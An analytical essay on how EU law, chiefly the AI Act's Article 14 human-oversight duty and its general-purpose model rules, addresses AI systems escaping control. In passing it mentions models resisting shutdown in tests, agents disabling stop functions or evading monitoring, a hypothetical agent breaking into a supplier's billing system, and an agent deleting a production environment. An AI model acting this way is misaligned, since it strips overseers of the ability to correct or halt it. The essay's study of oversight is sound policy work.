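Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, organised the opposition. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (Nevejans, 2018), she explained that the AI strategy the Commission was drafting might include legal personality for robots. More than 150 experts from 14 EU countries had signed by April, according to MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018), and 257 had signed by June.

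The letter's signatories argued on technical grounds that the Parliament had overestimated robots. Cuddy (2018), in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, reported that they blamed science fiction and sensational press announcements, and called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They then considered the existing models of legal personality. If robots were persons in the way humans are, they might acquire rights to pay or citizenship, which the signatories thought would conflict with human rights. Treating robots like companies would require humans to represent and direct them, and the third model, the trust of English law, would require a human trustee.

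The practical objection was that the status would weaken manufacturers' incentive to make robots safe. For example, if a manufacturer could pay €50,000 into a robot's fund and owe nothing more, it would have less reason to prevent an accident costing €5 million. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had not signed the letter, told Gizmodo that the status "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers".

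This objection is strong against limited liability but weaker against legal status itself, because a legislator could create electronic persons and still keep manufacturers fully liable. In *Apples, oranges, robots*, Pagallo (2018) thought much of the debate confused legal personality with legal agency. Enslaved people in ancient Rome were not legal persons, yet they could make contracts that created rights and obligations. The law can also hold people responsible for what someone or something else does, as it does with children and animals.

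Animals are the most useful example for loss of control. In English law, a keeper's liability for a dog bite can depend on whether they knew the dog had dangerous characteristics. The dog has no rights or duties, but the law still takes account of how it tends to behave. Lawmakers could likewise have rejected electronic persons and still required manufacturers to study how their machines tended to behave. Neither side gave this possibility much attention in the 2018 dispute, which was about legal status.

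### Why product law

The Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April 2018, promising ethical guidelines and guidance on how product liability law applied to new technology. Pagallo notes that the strategy did not mention electronic personhood. A group of 52 experts appointed by the Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines listed seven requirements, beginning with human agency and oversight, and advised stricter testing and governance where people could exercise less oversight. They mentioned artificial general intelligence and superintelligence only in a footnote on possible long-term concerns.

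The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 turned these ideas into a plan for legislation. Developers of high-risk AI would have to show that it met legal requirements before selling it, and AI would generally count as high-risk only if both the sector and the particular use were risky. The Commission also saw that a test before sale might not be enough. In an accompanying report on safety and liability, it suggested that a product that changed in important ways during its life might need a new risk assessment, which would focus on how the product's autonomous behaviour affected safety.

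The EU chose product law partly because it can legislate only where its treaties allow. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise national rules for the internal market, and product-safety laws had long rested on that article. At a seminar described in RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), the EU lawyer Sybe de Vries asked whether the EU had the power to create legal persons. He thought Article 114 might serve, but that an entirely new civil-law regime for robots would be difficult to achieve. The Parliament had cited Article 114 too, so the treaty did not rule out every other approach, but product law was the safest use of the article.

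The Commission also wanted a single market for AI, without different rules in each member state (de Graaf and Veldt, *The AI Act and Its Impact on Product Safety, Contracts and Liability*, 2022). The EU already had institutions for regulating products. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) counts 29 mostly product-specific directives within the EU's framework, which came with standards organisations, assessment bodies and market surveillance authorities. The adopted AI Act uses this system directly by providing that the word "product" in the EU's market surveillance regulation also covers AI systems (*AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). A new robotics agency, which the Parliament had suggested, would have taken years to build, so convenience probably mattered as much as any theory of what AI is.

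### The proposal of April 2021

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal defined an AI system as software that used one of a list of techniques and could, "for a given set of human-defined objectives", generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The list included ordinary statistics, and de Graaf and Veldt thought it far too broad. A program that averaged employees' appraisal scores could have counted as high-risk AI.

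The proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities and subliminal techniques that harm people. Each ban covered something people do with AI, which fits the view of AI as a tool. The proposal set only transparency duties for some other systems, such as chatbots, and no new duties for most AI.

Most of the text dealt with high-risk systems. An AI system could become high-risk in two ways:

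- **Through a regulated product.** The system was itself a product covered by listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws required an outside body to assess the product. AI controlling a lift's brakes would qualify. If the law let the manufacturer assess the product alone, the AI inside it was not high-risk by this route.
- **Through a listed use.** The provider intended the system for a use listed in one of eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI for screening job applicants would qualify, whatever technique it used.

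The adopted Act keeps both routes. It also exempts systems with listed uses if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people. The duties have been delayed until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

The provider of a high-risk system had to assess and reduce the system's risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation and make sure the system recorded events. The system also had to allow for human oversight and be appropriately accurate and secure. Providers of systems for listed uses could mostly check their own compliance. The main exception was remote biometric identification, which needed an outside assessor unless the provider had fully applied harmonised standards.

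These duties were very general and, as usual, left the detail to harmonised standards. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) shows that the requirements for AI were far less precise than is usual for products. The Commission's specifications for HIV tests state how many experiments to run, who should perform them and what results are good enough, while the Act requires only that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". When the Commission's research centre examined eight promising AI standards, it rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and detail. One existing standard for safety software recommended against using AI in safety-critical systems because AI components are so hard to verify.

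### Criticism of the product model

In an influential 2021 critique, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the draft AI Act stitched together parts of different areas of law, and that technical standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights would write the real rules. Providers would then check their own compliance, while people harmed by AI would have no right to complain to a regulator. The adopted Act includes that right, but the criticism of standards still applies. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that standards count as part of EU law although no parliament debates them and the EU's official journal does not print them in full.

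Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit later focused on the mismatch between product safety and fundamental rights. An engineer can set a limit on how much current may leak from a kettle, but no comparable threshold exists for acceptable discrimination. Courts usually settle such questions by weighing the circumstances of each case.

These critics mainly worried about people subject to AI decisions, such as job applicants and welfare claimants. Very little of the early debate was about systems escaping control, but the problem with standards is at least as serious for that risk. Auditors can compare a hiring system's error rates for men and women even if they disagree about what difference to allow, but they have no comparable measure of an agent's tendencies.

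### From "human-defined" to "implicit" objectives

The 2021 proposal addressed systems that change after sale. A provider could describe in advance how a system would continue to learn, and changes within that plan did not require a new assessment. The proposal also required providers to analyse "known and foreseeable risks", which could include a system exceeding its instructions, if the provider could foresee it. The evaluation then concentrated on risks from using the system for its intended purpose or from foreseeable misuse. None of these rules applied to the office agent unless its provider intended it for a listed use, and the text did not mention goals that no person had set.

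| Text | Objectives | Autonomy | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's resolution, 2017 | Not mentioned | Acting without external control | Learning, as an optional feature |
| Expert group, 2019 | A "complex goal" given to the system | Choosing the best action | May adapt after seeing the effects of its actions |
| Commission's proposal, 2021 | Human-defined | Not in the definition | Not in the definition |
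| Adopted Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Varying levels | Possible after deployment |

De Graaf and Veldt preferred the expert group's definition because they saw self-learning and autonomous behaviour as the source of the special risks. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, proposed a narrower definition in November 2021 to exclude ordinary software. By December 2022 its text referred to "elements of autonomy" and no longer required humans to define the objectives. The Parliament adopted the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" in June 2023.

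That November, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) made a similar change to its 2019 definition, the source of the words "human-defined objectives". It explained that objectives could be implicit in rules or training data, and that some systems could learn new ones. ChatGPT was one of its examples. The EU's final wording closely follows the OECD's, largely because legislators wanted an internationally recognised definition.

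The new definition does not require that anyone chose the system's objectives, so a provider cannot argue that a system falls outside the Act because the system developed its own. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, add that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose, which is close to a description of misalignment. But the definition only determines which systems the Act covers, and the article on risk management does not explicitly require providers to look for such a difference. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act as a whole still rests on a tacit assumption that AI systems have clear limits when deployed and that their risks stay fairly stable.

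## The EU's human oversight duty and what it assumes about the system

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, meaning that a person can monitor a system in use and override or stop it. It is the only duty on high-risk systems that is mainly about this ability to intervene, and the closest the Act comes to a rule against loss of control for AI systems, as distinct from the models inside them. Article 14 would apply to the office agent only if the agent were high-risk, so suppose that its provider now sells it for screening job applicants. It reads applications, ranks the candidates, emails some of them with questions and rejects others.

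### What Article 14 requires

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The Act does not define "effectively", and many disputes about Article 14 will probably be about what that word means.

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that may emerge when someone uses the system for its intended purpose or misuses it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Article 14 can therefore cover behaviour that no one requested, as long as it threatens one of these interests. For example, if the recruitment agent starts searching applicants' private social media accounts without instruction, the risk has emerged during the system's intended use, even though nobody misused it.

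Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a cap on the number of emails the agent can send in a day. It can also specify measures for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, such as having a recruiter approve every rejection.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

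- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a system produces;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

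Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. No other part of the article specifies how many people must do the checking.

A separate article sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. Otherwise they are free to organise their own resources. Neither article limits how many systems one person may oversee or sets a minimum time for each decision. By contrast, the UN rule on motorway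 driving gives a driver at least ten seconds to take over.

### Does it assume a passive system?

Critics say that Article 14 suits a system that produces an output and then waits for a person to interpret, accept or reject it. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, argue that the oversight rules presuppose that people can understand a system's behaviour and can halt or reverse its actions. An agent may act too fast for people to do either. It may also have no safe state to return to, because stopping it cannot undo completed actions such as payments. They cite Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed misconfigured permissions.

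The wording of paragraph 4 partly supports them. Three of the five abilities concern the system's output. These fit a credit-scoring program very well but the recruitment agent less well, since an applicant may have read a rejection email before anyone at the firm has interpreted it. But the first and last abilities concern the system's operation, and under paragraph 3, how much oversight is enough depends partly on the system's level of autonomy. A provider that gave the agent more freedom without changing the oversight would have trouble showing that it had complied.

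Recital 73, which explains the article, is the best evidence that the article does not assume a passive system. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 73* page, oversight measures should guarantee, where appropriate, that the system has built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and that it responds to the human operator. A passive system would not need such constraints, because a program that only produces scores cannot override anything. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained almost the same words, so the idea predates today's agents.

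However, a recital is not binding on its own, although courts use recitals to interpret the articles. Article 14 does not explicitly require constraints that the system cannot override, so a provider could install a stop button that the agent can disable and claim to have met the letter of paragraph 4. Recital 73 strongly supports the reply that, under paragraph 1, nobody can "effectively" oversee a system that can switch off its own stop function. This matters in practice because some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests.

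*AI Agents Under EU Law* also supports enforcing limits outside the model, because training could lead a model to evade oversight even when its instructions forbid this. The model may have learned from examples of people evading oversight, or its training may have rewarded evasion because that helped it complete tasks. A limit outside the model could, for instance, let the recruitment agent's email account send only to addresses on the application forms.

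Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, make nearly the opposite complaint, that Article 14 treats oversight as a relationship between two minds because the overseer must "understand" the system and "interpret" its output. This seems overstated, since a crane operator must also understand what a crane can lift. They also argue that this language shifts responsibility from structural safeguards to the overseer's vigilance. Gardhouse and Oueslati similarly object that the Act treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention.

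Article 14 allows for an active system, but most of what it gives the overseer was designed for a passive one. How much this matters depends on how well people can supervise active systems.

### How well people oversee automated systems

Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, mostly with systems that give advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid and some without. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

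Professionals can also be misled by a system's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. They had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

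Article 14 responds to automation bias by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of it. This may achieve little, because a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that the bias affects novices and experts alike and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on a recruiter's screen but does not control the employer's target of 200 applications a day.

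There is less evidence on how people supervise agents, and much of it comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed usage logs from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks these users had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but the data do not show whether they intervened at the right moments or how much they missed.

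Anthropic has also reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. This doesn't prove that they approve without reading, because most of the requests may well be harmless. But if approving is nearly always right, it becomes a habit that is hard to break when a request should be refused.

These figures come from programmers, who can usually undo a bad edit and are often better than most people at judging what the agent is doing. A recruiter supervising an agent has neither advantage. The laboratory experiments tested people on single pieces of advice rather than long chains of actions, so they are also an imperfect guide. If anything, they probably understate the problem for agents, since the radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and could examine any case.

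A regulator could test how well a particular system's overseers perform. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies of whether oversight works. A checklist would record that the recruitment agent has a stop button and that the recruiter has attended a course. An empirical test could plant bad decisions among the real ones and count how many the recruiter catches, as airports do by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Only an empirical test gives much information about whether oversight is "effective", but Article 14 does not require one.

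### When review becomes nominal

Even an unbiased reviewer can check only so many actions an hour. Suppose an agent takes N actions an hour and a reviewer needs M seconds to judge each one. If N × M exceeds 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour, a single reviewer has to skip some actions or rush them all. In the table, M is 30 seconds, the assumed time for a proper check.

| Actions per hour | Reviewers needed | Time one reviewer has per action | Share one reviewer can check properly |
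|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.25 | 120 seconds | 100% |
| 120 | 1 | 30 seconds | 100% |
| 600 | 5 | 6 seconds | 20% |
| 3,600 | 30 | 1 second | 3% |

One reviewer can check at most 120 actions an hour, and fewer in practice because people need breaks. Ten agents that each act once a minute take 600 actions an hour, so the firm would need at least five full-time reviewers, which might cost more than having people do the screening. With one reviewer, the firm would still have an official overseer and a recorded approval for every action, but the approvals would mean very little.

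Thirty seconds may also be too short to review an action. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that a sequence of actions can be a violation even if each action is harmless. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential database and to send emails, and the harm comes from doing one after the other. The reviewer then has to look back over the earlier steps, and Kaptein et al. report seeing tasks that took thousands of steps. If this raises the time per action to two minutes, one reviewer can handle only 30 actions an hour. Kaptein et al. work for or with a company in this business, and their paper contains no measurements, but this argument does not depend on any.

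The usual solution is to have software select the actions that a person should see. Suppose the ten agents take 4,800 actions in an eight-hour day, and one in 1,000 is harmful. A filter flags 5% of all actions, including 90% of the harmful ones. The reviewer then has a manageable 30 actions an hour, with two minutes for each. But fewer than one in 50 of the flagged actions is harmful, so the reviewer spends nearly the whole day correctly approving harmless ones. If they still catch 80% of the harmful actions that reach them, about 1.3 of the day's 4.8 harmful actions get through. Most of the safety depends on the filter, which is the kind of technical infrastructure that Gardhouse and Oueslati find missing from Article 14.

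Oversight does not have to involve checking individual actions. A commentary on the Act, In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, gives the example of a system that decides on pay rises, where the overseer might check only that the results stay within a set level of parity. This works for discrimination because it shows up in overall results. It would not help if an agent sent one applicant's medical history to the wrong person, which cannot be undone. For irreversible actions that leave an unacceptable risk, *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that reviewing them afterwards is not enough and that people must be able to intervene in real time, for instance through confirmation prompts before high-impact steps. A firm could keep the number of prompts manageable by using them only for those steps.

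The same paper cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. In the example, the log records that the recruiter approved every action that went wrong. An inspector could better judge whether the oversight was real by asking for N and M than by checking the log for approvals.

### The Machinery Regulation's different approach

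The EU has written more concrete rules for machines that act on their own. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. It refers to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", a phrase meant for machine learning. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as this behaviour evolves after sale, if they are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market.

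The control system of such a machine must not cause it to act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. These requirements apply to the machine itself, whether or not anyone is watching. Article 14 has no equivalent, although Recital 73 comes close. A comparable rule for the recruitment agent would require its provider to define what the agent may do and ensure it can do nothing else.

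The regulation also has rules for supervising autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless tractor. A supervisor must be able to remotely stop the tractor, restart it or move it to a safe position. The tractor has to give the supervisor an accurate picture of what it is doing and an alert when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires intervention. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly, which is sensible because people are bad at constant monitoring. Article 14, by contrast, requires that an overseer be able to detect anomalies but does not require the system to report them.

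Assessment is also stricter for self-evolving machine learning that performs a safety function in a machine. An outside body has to assess it, while the provider of a recruitment system can check its own compliance.

These rules would be hard to apply directly to software agents, because an office agent's tasks are open-ended, while a tractor works within the boundaries of a field. The term "self-evolving" also doesn't fit agents built on language models well, since the model's weights usually stay fixed once it is in use. Such an agent can behave in ways that surprise its maker without having evolved. Still, the regulation shows that EU lawmakers could write a binding limit on what an autonomous system does, and they did so a year before adopting the AI Act.

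The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation originally applied together to AI in machinery. In 2026 the EU moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's annexes where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The legislators did this because they feared overlaps, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. The Commission must now write the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into the Machinery Regulation itself. These changes must apply by 2 August 2028, according to a UK government memorandum to the Northern Ireland Assembly. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, says that until then manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that they comply with the corresponding machinery requirements.

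### Missing standards and postponed duties

That option is of little use until the standards exist. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them at the Commission's request. The standard for Article 14 would have to specify what the Act leaves open, such as whether a stop function must withstand the system's own actions and how to decide whether a reviewer has enough time.

By 2026 work on the standards was well behind schedule. The standard on quality management, which covers a provider's internal procedures, has been published, according to a list on the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. Drafts on risk management (CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and logging (CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) went out to national members for comment in May. Human oversight was previously covered in the same draft as logging and transparency, but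 the Luxembourg list now includes a separate draft for it, which is still under development.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on delayed standards that get a positive response at the comment stage, and to deal with any comments in the next version. This is a reasonable way to get standards published. However, Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to explain how providers can meet the oversight duty for autonomous agents, and a comment asking for this could now arrive too late for the first edition.

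The delay also helped to change the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that the late standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. Article 14 and the other requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains.

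The postponement makes more sense for providers than for the people their systems affect, because a company can hardly build to an unfinished standard. But Article 14's general requirements were already law, and providers could have met some of them without a standard, for instance by keeping the stop function outside the agent's control. As things stand, a driverless tractor will have to meet binding limits on its behaviour more than ten months before a recruitment agent needs any human oversight under the Act.

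According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, systems that reach the market before the relevant date are also generally exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that launches its recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without complying with Article 14, unless replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change.

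## General-purpose models enter the AI Act, 2022 to 2024

The recruitment agent runs on a model that its provider probably licensed from another company. Only that company can retrain the model if it tends to exceed its instructions, but the Commission's 2021 proposal gave the company no duties. Legislators added rules for general-purpose AI models later in the negotiations, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. These are the main rules in the Act relevant to the behavior of an agent with no high-risk use, such as the original office agent.

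### A law that needs a purpose

The high-risk rules rely on intended purpose at almost every step. The European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) even defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. But a language model that can draft a contract, rank job applicants or write malware has no single use. Its developer could declare every use, which would raise the same problem as for the office agent, or declare none and have no duties.

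Under the 2021 proposal, a developer that declared no intended purpose for its model had a much lighter regulatory burden, because the duties fell on whoever gave the model a purpose. That might be a ten-person firm selling recruitment software. The firm could not inspect the training data or change the model's weights, so it would have been responsible for behaviour it could not correct.

The problem remains for systems, as distinct from models. The Commission issued draft guidance on multi-purpose systems in May 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. The provider of the office agent could therefore avoid the high-risk rules by excluding those uses in its documentation and sales material, without changing how the agent behaves.

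### From ChatGPT to the deal of December 2023

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the text was not a response to it. The Council tried to bring general-purpose AI under the high-risk rules. If customers might use a system for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to meet a version of the high-risk requirements that the Commission would adapt later. Providers would be exempt if they excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions, provided they did so in good faith and had no reason to expect misuse.

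This approach treated a general-purpose system as one with a long list of possible purposes. It would have covered an agent that wrongly rejected job applicants, but not one that broke into a supplier's billing system while doing ordinary office work. ChatGPT also made the approach hard to defend politically, because millions of people were soon using one system for homework, programming and medical questions, purposes no one had assigned to it.

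The Parliament's text of 14 June 2023 directly regulated "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before and throughout development, whatever the model's eventual use. They would also have to achieve appropriate levels of several qualities, including "corrigibility", which AI safety researchers use to mean that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. The Parliament did not define the term, and there was no agreed way to measure it. Even so, the requirement was probably the closest any version of the Act came to a direct duty to keep a model under control.

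Talks between the two institutions stalled in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, the three governments argued that the risk comes from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, which describe a model's capabilities and limitations, with no penalties at first. Commercial interests also contributed to the opposition, as Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany hoped to compete with American developers and lobbied against the rules.

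The governments' objection to untested rules was reasonable, since nobody knew in 2023 what a good safety evaluation of a foundation model looked like. Their main argument works for many harms, such as a biased hiring decision, which an employer can detect and correct, but it works badly for loss of control. If a model tends to disable its own monitoring, every firm that builds on it inherits that tendency, and none of them can train it away as the developer can.

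Negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online. It created two tiers of duties, with documentation and copyright duties for all general-purpose models and safety duties for the most capable. It included the codes the three governments had wanted, but as a way of meeting binding duties, with fines for providers who fail to comply. The agreed text no longer included the word "corrigibility". The Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 and the Council in May.

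### How much computing makes a systemic risk

The adopted definition of a general-purpose AI model requires "significant generality" and the ability to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Nobody can list those tasks in advance, so the European Commission relies mainly on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) for models that generate language or that generate images or video from text. A model trained only to play chess would normally fall outside the definition even if its training used ten times that much compute.

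The safety duties apply to models with *high-impact capabilities*, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, and this original presumption still appears on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, updated to July 2026. In late 2023, outside estimates placed very few models above that threshold, including GPT-4. By July 2025 the threshold covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

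For many large language models, a simple formula gives the approximate compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, or adjustable weights, in the model. D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes during training. The formula multiplies by 6 because each token requires about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

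| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The first row is one of the Commission's own examples, and the other two are illustrations. The formula covers only the training run, while the legal threshold covers cumulative compute, including the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model had a 500-billion-parameter model write 5 trillion tokens, then kept the best tenth for training. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this step adds about 5 × 10^24 operations. The total is then 1.13 × 10^25, which is above the threshold only because the Commission also counts the compute used to generate the discarded text.

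When a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation, the developer doesn't have to count the compute that went into the large model. A distilled model could therefore be nearly as capable as the large one and still fall below the threshold. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and it is a worse proxy for propensity, since two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in how readily they break rules. The main advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

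A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. It cannot do so by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission sensibly considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. The Commission also expects the required level of capability to rise over time. This has the odd consequence that a provider notifying a new model in 2028 might escape the safety duties with capabilities that would have triggered them in 2025, though the model would be no safer in absolute terms.

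### Autonomy and systemic risk

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The criteria in the Act's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, and how many businesses and people use the model. *Recital 111* also mentions the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can access.

These last criteria are the most relevant to agents, but autonomy is only one piece of evidence. The Commission must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A less capable model that often ignored instructions would not qualify on that ground alone. Access to tools is also hard to assess at the model level, because others usually grant it later.

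The Act defines *systemic risk* more narrowly than the term's ordinary meaning. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to interests such as public safety. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". One office agent that logs in to a supplier's system and gives its owner a discount does not meet this test. But if 50,000 firms use agents that run on the same model, and the model tends to do this whenever it is asked to cut costs, the case for calling the risk systemic is much stronger.

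### Control and self-replication in Recital 110

None of these definitions refers to loss of control. The clearest reference is in Recital 110, which explains what systemic risks might include. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page first lists effects such as major accidents and disruption of critical sectors. It adds that risks can arise throughout a model's life, and that autonomy, access to tools and the possibility of removing guardrails influence them.

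The recital then lists risks that "international approaches" have identified. These include intentional misuse, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", models that copy themselves or train other models, and the capacity to control physical systems. Much of the list concerns what people might do with a model, such as developing weapons, but self-replication is something the model itself would do.

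Most of this passage is borrowed from two diplomatic texts. The wording on control comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at a British summit on AI safety on 1 November 2023. The items on self-replication and physical systems follow, almost word for word, a code of conduct that the G7 issued two days earlier. Negotiators reached their deal on the Act less than six weeks after the summit. Loss of control therefore seems to have entered the Act through texts that were still very new, which may explain why it is only loosely connected to the rest of it.

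The recital's borrowed wording leaves unclear whose intent matters, although the developer, the firm using the model and the public may want different things. In the billing example, the agent did pursue the owner's stated aim of a lower software bill. The wording also leaves unclear how severe or lasting a problem of control must be. It supports the wider definition of loss of control, since "issues of control" need not be permanent, but the Act's definition of systemic risk still requires a large-scale effect.

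Recital 110, like Recital 73 on human oversight, matters only as a guide to interpreting a binding article, in this case the meaning of "systemic risk" in Article 55. A provider that assessed its model for weapons and cyberattacks but ignored loss of control would have trouble justifying the omission. The 2025 Code of Practice later turned the recital's brief mention of control into specific measures.

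### The duties and their origin in product law

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, with some exemptions for open-source models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities and inform companies that build on the model about its "capabilities and limitations". They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The provider of the office agent would benefit most from the duty to inform companies that build on the model, but might not learn what the model tends to do under pressure unless the model's developer regards that as a limitation.

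Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, and open-source models are not exempt. The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises them:

- evaluate the model, including by *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and other threats.

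Product law influenced the wording of the duty to report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that tried to copy itself to an outside server and failed would not obviously qualify. This is a weakness, because aviation regulators learn a great deal from comparable near misses.

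The Act also kept other parts of product law for these models. The duties fall on a "provider", defined as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and no authority has to approve the model first. Once harmonised standards exist, a provider that follows them will have a presumption of conformity, as the maker of a bench saw does. Until then, it can rely on a code of practice or show compliance in another adequate way.

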